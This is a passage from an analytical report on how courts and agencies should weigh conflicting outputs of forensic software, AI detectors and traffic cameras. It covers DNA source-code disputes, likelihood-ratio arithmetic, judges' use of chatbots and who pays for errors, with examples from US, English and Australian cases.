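In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court applied similar reasoning to TrueAllele, one of the DNA programs that gave such different results for the plastic bag in California. Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use its results against Corey Pickett, and his lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics, the program's maker, offered a restricted inspection under an agreement that would have made the defence's expert liable for $1 million if the code leaked. Its founder, Mark Perlin, also argued that reading the code would be pointless, since its roughly 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour.

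The court ordered Cybergenetics to give the defence access, under a protective order, to TrueAllele's code and to records of its bugs, changes and tests. A defendant has to show a specific need for such material, and Pickett's experts had explained what they wanted to check and why. The court held that the defence needed the code to challenge the program properly at a hearing on its reliability, but it did not find the program unreliable.

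Perlin's figure assumes that a reviewer would read every line at the same slow pace. Reviewers can concentrate on the parts that matter most, and they sometimes find something important. After a federal judge ordered the release of the code for FST, a DNA program that New York City's laboratory had developed, a defence expert found that it left some loci out of its calculations under certain conditions, which the laboratory's published description hadn't mentioned. The laboratory maintained that FST was still reliable, but the defence could not have known to question that step without seeing the code.

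New York's highest court reached the opposite result from *Pickett* in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). A jury had convicted John Wakefield of murder partly on TrueAllele results, and his lawyers had never seen the source code. The court upheld the conviction, finding that validation studies and peer-reviewed research were enough to show that scientists generally accepted the program. It also held that Wakefield had no constitutional right to confront the code as a witness, since Perlin had testified and been cross-examined. Judge Jenny Rivera thought the trial court should not have admitted the results without an independent review of the code, but that the error hadn't affected the verdict.

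The court in *Pickett* ruled before trial, so it could order access without endangering a verdict, while the court in *Wakefield* had to decide whether a conviction should stand. Even so, *Pickett*'s approach to secrecy is better. A company that sells evidence for use in murder trials should expect the defence to examine how its product works, and a protective order gives the company reasonable protection against competitors.

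Code review would not settle every dispute between DNA programs. A program with flawless code could still mistake noise for DNA, which was the main issue in the California drug case.

### What should the vendor of a trained model disclose?

Source code is even less informative about a program that has learned from examples. The code for a camera that detects phones might consist mainly of standard instructions for multiplying numbers. A set of learned values called weights, often many millions of them, determines which drivers the camera flags. An expert who reads through the weights will learn almost nothing about why the camera mistook a wallet for a phone.

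The surrounding code is still worth checking, because it applies the threshold and may crop or shrink the photograph before the model processes it. A cropping mistake could cut off half of the driver's hand. But the other side will usually learn more by running the exact version of the model that produced the evidence.

An expert could, for example, submit 300 photographs of drivers holding dark wallets. Suppose the hypothetical camera from the beginning of this report, which wrongly flags 1% of drivers without phones, flags 45 of these photographs. That is 15%, and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 11% and 20%. If the accused driver says the object was a wallet, the relevant likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.15, or 6, not 90. The 1% error rate was accurate overall, but it was measured mostly on drivers who weren't holding anything that looked like a phone.

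The expert could also make small changes to the disputed photograph itself. If making it slightly brighter lowers the score from 0.81 to 0.40, there is little reason to trust the original score. A stable score is more reassuring, although the model could be making the same mistake on every version.

To plan such tests, an expert needs to know what the training data contained and how the vendor validated the model. A description of the training images may be enough, which would avoid handing over thousands of photographs of strangers. The vendor should also disclose the model's error rates under different conditions, such as at night, and any errors customers have reported.

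Vendors legitimately worry about unlimited access because, for example, a student who could run an AI-text detector as often as they liked might keep rewording an essay until it passed. A court or university could have a neutral examiner run the tests, or limit how many each side may submit. It should not accept the vendor's own validation study as a substitute for these tests, because the study may not cover the situation in dispute.

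Testing can also miss errors. The XV3 passed thousands of tests because its errors appeared only with unusual combinations of vehicle, speed and camera position. A trained model can have similar errors, and an expert who doesn't know where to look may need a very large number of images to find one.

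## How should a decision-maker choose between two conflicting outputs?

A judge, agency or university panel with two conflicting outputs should ask six questions, in this order:

1. Did both machines observe the same thing at the same time?
2. Are both records intact?
3. What input did each machine receive, and what threshold did it apply?
4. Has anyone validated each machine in conditions like these?
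5. Are the machines' errors independent?
6. If doubt remains, who carries the burden of proof?

The decision-maker starts with questions that are inexpensive to answer or could end the conflict. Comparing clocks and positions may show that both machines were right, as the radar gun and the tracker could have been in Shaun Malone's case, which would make a study of either one unnecessary. Checking the records comes next because every later test relies on them. If one file is forged, the conflict is over, although the other machine may still be wrong.

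The decision-maker should check inputs and thresholds before validation because an error rate applies only to a particular version, setting and kind of input. They should also compare the scores behind the labels. According to Roth, John Buckleton testified in the *Hillary* case that he treated likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. In the California drug case, STRmix's result favoured the defendant by 24 to 1 and TrueAllele's by 1.2 million to 1. By Buckleton's convention, the first would be "inconclusive" and the second an exclusion, so someone who heard only those labels wouldn't know that both results favoured the defendant.

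Roth would also make prosecutors disclose every earlier run of a DNA program on the sample, much as they must already disclose certain earlier statements by their witnesses. She compares withholding those runs to photographing an accident scene from several angles and showing the court only the most helpful picture.

A validation study is useful only if its samples resemble the disputed one. *When algorithms testify* (Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski, 2026) reports that scientists consider DNA-mixture software promising but not yet well validated outside certain ranges. Roth points out that validation studies often use easier mixtures than those in real cases. If only one of two machines has passed tests on samples like the disputed one, its output deserves more weight, even if the other has the better overall record.

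### What are two conflicting results worth together?

Suppose an insurer receives a photograph of a flooded kitchen and suspects it is AI-generated. In this invented example, 5% of claimants' photographs are fake. Detector A catches 85% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. Detector B catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine photographs. Detector A flags the kitchen photograph and Detector B clears it.

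| Of 10,000 photographs | Fake | Genuine | Share that are fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| A flags | 425 | 95 | 82% |
| A flags and B clears, if their errors are independent | 85 | 86 | 50% |

Likelihood ratios give the same answer. A's flag has a ratio of 0.85 / 0.01 = 85, and B's clearance has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. The odds start at 1 to 19, so

1/19 × 85 × 0.22 ≈ 1

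which means even odds, or 50%.

A is a much better detector than B, and its flag is far stronger evidence than B's clearance. But because fakes are rare, always believing A would still be wrong about half the time when A flags a photograph and B clears it. If 20% of the photographs were fake, the same two results would mean about an 83% chance that the photograph is fake.

The multiplication works only if the detectors' errors are independent. B must be equally likely to miss a fake whether or not A catches it, and equally likely to flag a genuine photograph whether or not A flags it. Detectors trained on similar images may well fail both conditions. In the next table, each detector keeps its original error rates, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

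| How the errors overlap | Fakes that A flags and B clears | Genuine photographs that A flags and B clears | Probability of a fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 85 | 86 | 50% |
| B misses every fake that A misses | 25 | 86 | 23% |
| B also flags 60% of the genuine photographs that A flags | 85 | 38 | 69% |
| Both kinds of overlap | 25 | 38 | 40% |

If B misses every fake that A misses, it has few misses left among the fakes that A catches, so when B clears a photograph that A flagged, that is strong evidence that it is genuine. Shared false positives have the opposite effect. If A's flag were a false alarm, B would often have flagged the photograph too, so the fact that B cleared it makes a false alarm less likely.

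Depending on how much the two detectors' errors overlap, the same published error rates are consistent with any probability from 21% to 100%. To narrow that range, someone has to run both detectors on the same samples, whose correct answers are known, and count each combination of results. Researchers found a correlation of about 0.25 between the misses of Binoculars and Pangram on AI text. A correlation of 0.25 in the kitchen example would lower the probability from 50% to about 44%.

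Adding more detectors and taking a majority vote helps little if the detectors tend to make the same errors. Suppose three detectors have B's error rates. A shared weakness makes all three flag the same 8% of genuine photographs, and random errors bring each detector's false-positive rate to 10%. A majority then wrongly flags 8.1% of genuine photographs, compared with 2.8% if all their errors were independent. Three flags have a likelihood ratio of at most 10, whereas multiplying the separate ratios, which assumes independence, gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. In the kitchen example, three flags would put the probability that the photograph is not genuine at no more than 34%, rather than the 96% implied by multiplying the ratios.

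An insurer that refuses to pay because of fraud usually has to prove it, so the insurer loses if the evidence leaves a 50% chance of fraud, even though the photograph may be fake. The burden of proof comes last because it settles the case without showing which machine's output was correct, and applying it sooner would mean ignoring evidence.

### Which procedures can help?

A judge could exclude both outputs, but doing so can favour one side. In the kitchen example, it lowers the probability of a fake from 50% back to 5%, which matters once there is other evidence. Suppose the claimant can't produce the original image file, and that this is four times as likely if the photograph is fake as if it is genuine. The probability of a fake is then 80% if the judge considers both detectors and 17% if the judge considers neither. Exclusion makes sense when nobody has shown that either machine is reliable,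 but a conflict alone doesn't prove that both are unreliable.

A blind test on known samples gives more direct evidence. The people who run the machines don't learn the correct answers until they have reported their results. The test need not be large. Given 100 genuine photographs, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate will flag three or fewer about 98% of the time, whereas one with a 10% rate will flag that few less than 1% of the time. The samples should resemble the disputed item, for example photographs of other damaged rooms taken with the claimant's model of phone. Even then, a test can miss rare faults, as the approval tests of the Leivtec XV3 speed camera did.

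A third tool can also help if its errors are independent of the first two tools' errors. A third detector with B's error rates would raise the 50% to 89% if it flagged the photograph, or lower it to 18% if it cleared the photograph. The parties should agree on the tool before anyone runs it. Otherwise, a party can keep trying tools until one gives the answer that party wants. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 10% of genuine photographs, there is a 65% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine photograph.

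Human inspection works best when the answer is visible, as with a number plate. Even then, the machine's output can influence the person checking it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms shown with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

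The order in which a computer lists possible matches can also influence forensic examiners. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror and colleagues gave 23 fingerprint examiners computer-generated lists of possible matches during their normal casework, and changed the position of the true match. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, sometimes when the correct print was further down.

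Roth warns that fact-finders may overlook a tool's errors because the tool seems objective. But people don't always defer to machines. Reviewers of images from Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras rejected about 95% of what the AI flagged. They had the photographs in front of them and expected to reject most flags. A court has fewer chances to learn that a machine is often wrong. It can reduce the risk of overlooking errors by having someone inspect the image and record a conclusion before seeing either machine's output.

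Few people can inspect a DNA mixture or a laser scanner's data in this way, so a court may need its own expert. Rule 706 lets American federal judges appoint one, whom both sides may question. *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), a survey by Cecil and Willging for the Federal Judicial Center, found that only about a fifth of the judges who responded had ever appointed an expert, and that the outcome almost always agreed with the expert's advice. The experts may have been right, or judges may defer to experts they chose themselves. An appointed expert may also leave the conflict unresolved, as the one in the Mannheim speeding case did.

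A joint statement costs less, because the parties' own experts write it. English courts can order opposing experts to meet and list what they agree on, what they dispute, and why. Studies of this approach mostly report what judges, lawyers and experts think of it, which doesn't show that it leads to more accurate decisions. In the California DNA dispute, the rival camps published their reruns of STRmix only after the case had ended. A joint statement could have given the judge those results before the hearing and narrowed the argument to whether a few faint peaks were really DNA.

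### What happened when judges ran the tools themselves?

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a case in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, the beneficiary of a family trust complained that his aunt, the trustee, had kept a house in the Bahamas too long. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the trust would have earned by selling the house in 2004 and investing the money. Ranson had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, but he couldn't remember what he had asked it or explain how it reached its answer.

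The judge, Jonathan Schopf, tried Copilot himself. He asked for the value of $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021. On three court computers, Copilot returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small, but wrote that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

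Variation on its own is weak evidence of error. The three computers' figures differed by about 0.3%, and STRmix also gives slightly different answers from run to run because its search is partly random. The closeness of the figures isn't good evidence of accuracy either, because all three computers used the same product and could have repeated the same mistake. Each figure implies growth of a little under 8.7% a year. An ordinary calculation from the fund's published returns would have shown independently whether that rate was right.

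Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it recommended having experts verify them. He took this as a sign that Copilot's developers saw the need for human supervision. The recommendation isn't evidence of how often Copilot miscalculates, since a chatbot can produce such a caution without having tested anything.

Ranson couldn't reconstruct the question he had asked Copilot, so nobody could check what input had produced its figures. That was a much better reason to disregard them. His estimate had other serious faults. It started more than three years before the trust owned the house, and it left out the $485,000 that the house eventually sold for. Schopf had already rejected the estimate for such reasons, so Copilot didn't decide the case. He still held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a hearing should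 determine whether experts in the field generally accept the method.

Schopf admitted both of Ranson's reports and then gave them no weight, but later accounts have made the ruling sound stricter than it was. In a comment to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for its January 2026 hearing on Rule 707, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defence lawyers, cited *Weber* as a case that excluded an AI-generated expert declaration.

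Judges on opposite sides of an appeal used the same chatbot in *Ross v. United States* (2025). Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car for about an hour and 20 minutes on a 98°F day, with the windows open a few inches. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed her conviction for animal cruelty. The majority held that the prosecution hadn't proved how hot the car became or that the dog had shown signs of suffering from the heat.

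Judge Deahl dissented, arguing that the danger was common knowledge. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car in such heat was harmful, and it answered yes. Three law clerks ran the same query and got slightly different answers that all began with "Yes". Deahl then described an earlier case to ChatGPT, in which the court had reversed the conviction of someone who left a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F. This time ChatGPT answered that it depended on several factors.

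The majority responded with a query based on another precedent, in which the court had held that prosecutors failed to prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT's estimate was $3,000 to $5,000, which seemed to contradict the court. Deahl then rephrased the question, asking whether the car was worth more than $1,000 beyond a reasonable doubt. The new answer was that it likely was, but that certainty would depend on details such as the car's condition and mileage.

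The two answers about the Dodge differed because the questions set different standards of proof. The wording of a question to a chatbot can act like a detector's threshold, so a judge who chooses the wording may also determine the answer. The clerks' results added little because four answers from one program count for little more than one. No chatbot could have determined how hot Ross's car was, and Deahl's question about the dog also left out that the car seemed to be in the shade and that an animal control officer thought the dog looked fine, both of which the majority considered important.

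Deahl acknowledged that ChatGPT was not a good guide to common knowledge, since it could also name the forty-first element of the periodic table. The majority shared his doubts. Judge Howard, in a separate opinion, approved of how both the majority and Deahl had used ChatGPT because neither had let it make the decision. He worried more about judges uploading confidential drafts to tools that train on them.

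The majority's treatment of the dog's barking is a better model for deciding between conflicting explanations. The prosecution blamed the barking on the heat, and Ross blamed it on separation anxiety. The majority found both explanations equally plausible, so the barking couldn't help the prosecution meet its burden. It also refused to count Ross's failure to offer contrary evidence against him, as the dissent had, because a criminal defendant doesn't have to prove anything. By the same reasoning, a driver without a data log is entitled to the same standard of proof as a driver with one.

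Judges who run their own tests should give the parties the exact question, the program's version and every answer, and let them respond before the ruling. Roth mentions a proposal for AI to serve as a court-appointed witness that advises judges on scientific evidence. Courts would at least have to let both sides test that AI.

### Should courts examine the machine, the process or the people?

Roth argues that a machine, like a witness, can be a source whose credibility needs testing. Its output may be false because of its design, ambiguous, or based on a faulty analysis. Cross-examining the operator may reveal none of these problems. She therefore proposes giving the other side access to the program before trial so they can enter their own assumptions and see how the result changes. She also suggests that courts might require a second machine's opinion before relying on some kinds of software.

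In the kitchen example, requiring a flag from both detectors would reduce false detections among 10,000 photographs from 95 to about 10, but also correct detections from 425 to 340. If B repeated 60% of A's false positives, 57 false detections would remain. A second machine's output is therefore valuable only if someone has checked that the machines err independently.

Roth writes that such a rule would have ended the *Hillary* prosecution before trial, because TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. That seems doubtful, since the prosecution went to trial even after the judge excluded the STRmix result. The rule would more likely have kept out the DNA statistics, as the judge's ruling did.

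In *Beyond the Witness*, Cheng and Nunn distinguish evidence that depends on a particular person from evidence produced by a standardised process. They give the example of someone who uses two years of electricity bills to prove that she had to draw extra power. A certificate from the electricity company would make the bills admissible, but it would be more useful to know whether the company measured and billed the same way in both years. For evidence of this kind, Cheng and Nunn would rely less on cross-examination and give the parties more access to the process and more chances to test it. They criticise *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), in which the U.S. Supreme Court required a laboratory analyst to testify in person. Their reason is that an analyst who handles hundreds of samples probably won't remember the disputed one.

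Roth's reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination* (2019), accepts most of their proposals but rejects the division between people and processes. A DNA report combines a machine's measurements, a laboratory's rules about which peaks to count, and an analyst's decisions about when to override those rules. The analyst in *Melendez-Diaz* had personally sworn to the result. Roth would choose the test based on what a jury needs to know, and would measure error rates for human judgments as well as machines.

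Her reply is more convincing when machine outputs conflict, because the cause is often a human choice, such as a threshold or an assumed number of contributors. But Cheng and Nunn are right that questioning the operators seldom reveals how often a machine errs.

*Beyond Cross-Examination* also points out that an experiment can show how often a DNA program wrongly links people to a sample, but can't easily show whether a likelihood ratio of 10 trillion is ten times too high. Smaller ratios are easier to check. If a program's ratios are correct, at most about one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher, and a laboratory can test that. Checking a ratio of 10 trillion this way would take trillions of comparisons. When two programs give enormous ratios that differ a thousandfold, there may be no practical way to tell which is more accurate.

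Roth's more recent *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law* extends her criticism to information from animals and from people who don't appear in court, since cross-examination can't expose the flaws in those sources either. Some judges have said that defendants can't practically confront a machine. Welton (2024) disagrees and sets out guidance for defendants and for lawyers with little money.

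Lawyers for Civil Justice is more pessimistic. Its comment to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists questions that a lawyer could ask a human expert but not a machine, including whether the same input could produce a different result. That example is poorly chosen, because anyone with access to the program can find out by running it again. Testing is much less able to show why a system reached one conclusion rather than another. Thomas Allman, a retired corporate lawyer, told the committee it should consider a presumption against admitting the output of systems that nobody can explain. A court applying that presumption might reject a well-tested detector and admit a poorly tested one that is easier to explain.

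The legal system also affects who investigates a conflict. Gless's *AI Based Evidence in Criminal Trials* discusses a Swiss case in which the authorities used alerts from a car's drowsiness detector as evidence that a driver who had injured someone had been unfit to drive. In Switzerland and Germany, the court leads the inquiry into the facts and usually appoints the expert, whereas in the United States each side normally hires its own. American procedure is more likely to produce a contradictory analysis, if both sides can pay for one. The Swiss and German approach gives a poor defendant access to a neutral expert, but that expert's mistakes may go unnoticed unless the defence can obtain the data and have someone else examine it.

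## Who pays when the machine is wrong?

Even a careful decision-maker will sometimes believe the wrong machine. The accused person usually bears the loss from a false positive, while the loss from a miss often falls on someone who never learns that a machine was involved.

| Error | Typical costs | Who bears them first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speeding or seatbelt fine | The fine, penalty points, time, legal fees, perhaps a licence | The driver |
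| Wrong accusation of AI writing | Lost marks, a disciplinary record, reputation | The student |
| Mass error that an agency has to undo | Refunds and staff time | The public body, and so taxpayers |
| Missed dangerous driver | Crashes | Other road users |
| Missed insurance fraud | The payout | The insurer, then its honest customers |

The vendor isn't in the last column because its losses come later, if at all, when a customer ends the contract, withholds payment or sues.

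The harm from misses is hard to measure. Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras automatically exclude any image in which the AI detects no possible offence, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. If a driver whom the AI wrongly cleared hits a cyclist a few minutes later, the cyclist has no reason to blame the camera. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, cites an evaluation that credited Queensland's traffic cameras with reducing crashes by 11.1% in 2018 and 10.9% in 2019. Those years predate the phone and seatbelt cameras, so the figures measure the benefit of camera enforcement in general, not the harm from AI misses.

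England gave up some of that benefit when it stopped relying on the motorway cameras that had applied out-of-date speed limits. The 154 cameras had been producing roughly 4,000 activations a day, fewer than two of them known to be wrong. In October 2025 National Highways had its supplier stop sending variable-speed data to the police. A year later, *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reported that ministers still couldn't say when the fix would be in place and that speeding drivers were escaping prosecution. Other road users bore the added risk, though few people would defend prosecuting drivers on evidence that officials knew to be unreliable.

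### Why might an innocent driver pay?

Suppose a driver who did nothing wrong receives a $190 ticket. Contesting it would cost $120 in time and expenses, with an even chance of winning. On average, contesting saves the driver $95, which is $25 less than it costs. A driver who cares only about money should therefore pay the ticket unless the chance of winning is above 120/190, or about 63%.

The answer is sensitive to the details:

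| Situation | Average cost of contesting | Cost of paying |
|---|---:|---:|
| Even chance of winning | $215 | $190 |
| 80% chance of winning | $158 | $190 |
| Even chance, but a conviction also adds $300 to insurance premiums | $365 | $490 |
| Even chance, and the court reimburses a winner's expenses | $155 | $190 |

Reimbursing drivers who win would make contesting worthwhile for this driver, even with the same fine and evidence. Some courts instead charge drivers who win. In Massachusetts, Ralph Sullivan paid $70 in non-refundable fees to defeat a $100 traffic ticket, and the state's highest court upheld the fees in 2011. An acquitted driver in England can usually recover legal costs from public funds, but only at legal-aid rates, which are well below what most private solicitors charge.

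The sum at stake can also grow during the dispute. One Australian family spent a year contesting a fine of about A$1,200 over how a passenger wore a seatbelt. They won, but by then the bill had risen to more than A$6,000, according to Guessing Headlights' *Woman Wins Year-Long Court Battle Fighting Unfair Seatbelt Ticket*.

Successful challenges are a poor guide to the number of errors because many people pay without contesting. AAP's *AI camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reported that authorities in Western Australia had withdrawn about 2,050 of more than 53,000 seatbelt fines in six months. WhichCar later put the number overturned at about 5,700, or roughly 7%. The true error rate could be higher, because that figure excludes innocent drivers who paid. It could also be lower. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said prosecutors were dropping cases in which drivers had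 reasonable defences, and some of those drivers' passengers really had worn their belts wrongly.

A driver who contests a ticket may also help other drivers. One driver's challenge on the M5 led National Highways to find the fault in its cameras. Suppose a challenge has a 1% chance of exposing an error that has cost 2,650 other drivers $190 each. Its expected benefit to them is about $5,000, but the person deciding whether to spend $120 on the challenge receives none of it. Too few people will therefore contest, even if each decides sensibly.

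### Why did Petaluma spend $15,000 on a $190 ticket?

The Petaluma police spent about $15,000 on Shaun Malone's case, roughly 79 times the $190 fine. Johnson reported that most of the money went to Stephen Heppe, the GPS expert. That included $5,000 for his testimony at a hearing that the court postponed after Malone's lawyer asked for more time. The department asked to be reimbursed for the $5,000, but the commissioner refused.

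The spending makes sense if the department was protecting its future cases. Suppose that losing would have led 1,000 more drivers to contest their tickets with GPS logs, and that each contest would have cost $120 in police time, for a total of $120,000. If spending $15,000 reduced the chance of losing from 40% to 20%, it would save $24,000 on average. Malone's family fought for two years even though they had no future cases to protect, but most drivers won't do the same.

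Legal scholar Marc Galanter described this imbalance in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). "Repeat players", who are often in court, can concede weak cases and fight the ones likely to produce a useful ruling, while "one-shotters" have only their own case. Pearls and Irritations' *Queensland's seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, an opinion piece, argues that the Australian government did this with Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. The government settled cases in the recipients' favour before a court could rule on the scheme. The article suggests that Queensland may be using the same tactic with seatbelt fines, but this is unconfirmed. Dropping a weak case is fair to that driver but leaves later drivers without a ruling to rely on.

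### How does the law divide the loss?

A traffic camera usually identifies a vehicle, so lawmakers have to decide whom to pursue. Many American programmes fine the registered owner, whoever was driving. In *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld $90 red-light camera fines of this kind, reasoning partly that owners can often recover the money from the person who borrowed the car. English law instead requires the vehicle's keeper to name the driver. A keeper who doesn't can get six penalty points and a fine of up to £1,000, while a minor speeding offence usually carries three points.

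Under both rules, the police don't have to identify a face in a photograph. The rules also shift part of the burden of an error to the owner. If a plate reader confuses an 8 with a B, someone whose car was 200 miles away may be accused and have to spend time showing where it was.

When an American government body takes someone's money or benefits, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure it must provide. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a written review, without a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the benefits, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the public interest, including the safeguard's cost. It held that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because Eldridge would receive back payments if he won. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's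 family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the payments stopped.

Even the error rate was disputed. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants appealed, but only 3.3% of all decisions. Western Australia's 7% appears to be a share of all fines, so the success rate among drivers who contested must have been higher.

Courts seldom put numbers on the *Mathews* factors, but a hypothetical camera programme shows how they interact. The programme issues 10,000 tickets, and a second human check costing $2 per ticket would prevent 100 wrong fines of $190. The check would cost $20,000 and save drivers $19,000, so it narrowly fails. If each wrong fine also adds $100 to a driver's insurance premiums, the saving is $29,000 and the check is worthwhile. A court also has to add up the losses of everyone affected, because the government will nearly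 always win if the court compares a single driver's $190 with the programme's $20,000.

The Supreme Court used the same test for refunds in *Nelson v. Colorado* (2017). When a court overturned a conviction, Colorado kept the fees and restitution the person had paid unless they proved their innocence by clear and convincing evidence in a separate civil case. The Court held this unconstitutional. Its ruling covers money the state took because of the conviction, but not lost wages or a private lawyer's bill.

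### What did agencies repay after mass errors?

| Programme | Fault | Number affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Queensland seatbelt cameras, 2021–23 | Double penalty points applied wrongly | 1,842 drivers | Minister promised to reverse the extra points; fines stood |
| New York bus cameras | Legal parking missing from the map; fines sent during a warning period | About 3,800 vehicles | Violations reversed and payments refunded |
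| English motorway cameras, 2021–25 | Delay between signs and cameras | About 2,650 activations | Refunds, points removed, some further costs |
| Irish camera on the N17, 2025 | No valid certificate | 1,871 notices | Notices revoked |

In Queensland, the extra points led to 121 licence suspensions. The state could restore the licences, but the drivers had already spent time without them. Information Age quotes the responsible minister, Mark Bailey, as saying that all the offences were correctly recorded and that the only fault was in how the system applied double points.

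New York's errors came from cameras on two bus routes. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports that more than 870 of the ticketed vehicles had been parked legally. George Han received about ten tickets. The City of New York's *MTA bus camera violations* lists a fine that starts at $50 and rises with each offence in a 12-month period to $250, so ten valid tickets would have cost him $2,000. The city's transport department said a person reviews every camera violation, but declined to explain how the reviewers had missed these errors.

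England's remedy goes further than a refund. The police are to contact everyone affected, according to *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, so drivers don't have to apply or decide whether to contest, although this helps only those the authorities identify. Those drivers can also send National Highways evidence of other costs, such as those of losing a licence, according to Westminster Brief's report of a House of Lords debate, *Motorway speed cameras*.

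*Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes an independent review, the Westall report, which found that National Highways first learned of a problem in January 2025 and missed ten opportunities to deal with it before the public announcement in December. At the average rate, about 500 of the wrong activations would have occurred between January and mid-October, when the cameras' data stopped reaching the police. Ministers then waited two months to tell the public. Lightwood said they had wanted an approved fix first, to avoid undermining confidence in enforcement.

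The police also cancelled cases in progress whether or not the fault had affected them. More than 36,000 drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025). There were only 2,650 known errors, so at least 33,000 of those drivers escaped a sanction even though nobody had found a mistake in their case.

Ireland's N17 speed camera had no reported false positives, and Garda Síochána's *Statement static speed camera N17* (2025) describes it as working and accurate but uncertified. By the time the police noticed, 923 drivers had paid fines. Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reported that faults with two static cameras had invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences and hundreds of thousands of euro in fines. The Australian Capital Territory had a similar problem. It paused its seatbelt fines because a legal document authorising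 the cameras didn't cover seatbelt offences, according to 4X4 Australia. In such cases the public pays for an administrative failure, and some drivers who broke the rules benefit.

### Was the camera wrong in the Queensland seatbelt case?

Hugo Burton, a 22-year-old software engineer, received a fine because his passenger had moved a seatbelt under his arm during a trip. He represented himself before a Queensland magistrate in January 2026 and won. In the ABC report *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*, McArthur (2026) presents the case as raising new concerns about the cameras' reliability.

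But the camera was right, and nobody disputed where the belt was. The magistrate, Kerry Magee, dismissed the fine because the prosecution hadn't excluded the possibility that Burton honestly and reasonably believed his passenger was wearing the belt properly. She accepted that he couldn't keep looking across while driving on a busy motorway. The dispute was about responsibility, so a second camera confirming the photograph would not have changed the result.

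Two other Australian cases are about what the image shows. Milly Bartlett, who faced a A$550 fine and eight penalty points, told McArthur that sunlight had made her belt look white and blend into her top in the black-and-white photograph. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* reports that a Queensland driver was fined A$1,161 for having a phone on his lap, although both images on the notice showed it in a windscreen mount. An official had reviewed the images and wrongly confirmed the offence.

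Better detection would help these drivers, but not drivers like Burton. Queensland has issued seatbelt notices to more than 130,000 drivers since November 2021, and each notice now carries a A$1,251 fine and four penalty points, according to *Harnessing AI*, an article about drivers' liability for their passengers. Swan's (2026) parliamentary petition, *Incorrect seatbelt wearing by vehicle passengers*, opposed penalising drivers for what adult passengers do and attracted 1,096 signatures. The state has since proposed to remove penalty points for passenger offences and to let drivers nominate the passenger, who would then pay the fine (Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads, *Transport and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2026*, 2026).

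### Does the loss reach the vendor?

A wrongly fined driver has no contract with the vendor, and negligence law in many countries restricts claims for purely financial loss. The driver will normally seek a refund from the public body, which may then try to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract. That contract may set a penalty for each error or include an indemnity, which is a promise by the vendor to cover claims that others make against the public body.

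A 2014 Maryland law requires speed-camera contracts to penalize contractors for excessive errors. If more than 5% of the violations a contractor submits in a year are erroneous for technical reasons under its control, it owes at least half the fine for each error, plus any refunds the local government has paid. On 100,000 violations with a $40 fine, 5,100 errors would cost the contractor at least $102,000 plus refunds, while 4,900 would cost it nothing under this provision. The money goes to the local government, so it doesn't compensate drivers for their time.

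Losing the contract may hurt a vendor more. In England, National Highways bought its cameras on the condition that they kept their official approval. When the Home Office revoked that approval in November 2026, National Highways moved to end its enforcement contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, and said it was considering other commercial and legal options. A claim could be complicated because the Westall report blames National Highways for much of the delay.

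A source told NBC New York that New York's bus-camera vendor was Hayden AI, which had an $83 million contract. The company declined to answer questions about the errors. Refunding 3,800 tickets at $50 each would cost $190,000, about 0.2% of the contract, so refunds alone would give a vendor of that size little reason to check its maps more carefully.

Immunity can also block a claim. Governments have some protection from lawsuits, and contractors sometimes share it. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal contractor loses that protection if it violates both the law and the government's explicit instructions. A vendor that followed an agency's instructions exactly has a stronger case for immunity, and the injured person may then be unable to recover from either the vendor or the agency.

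### Does the EU's new directive cover a wrongful fine?

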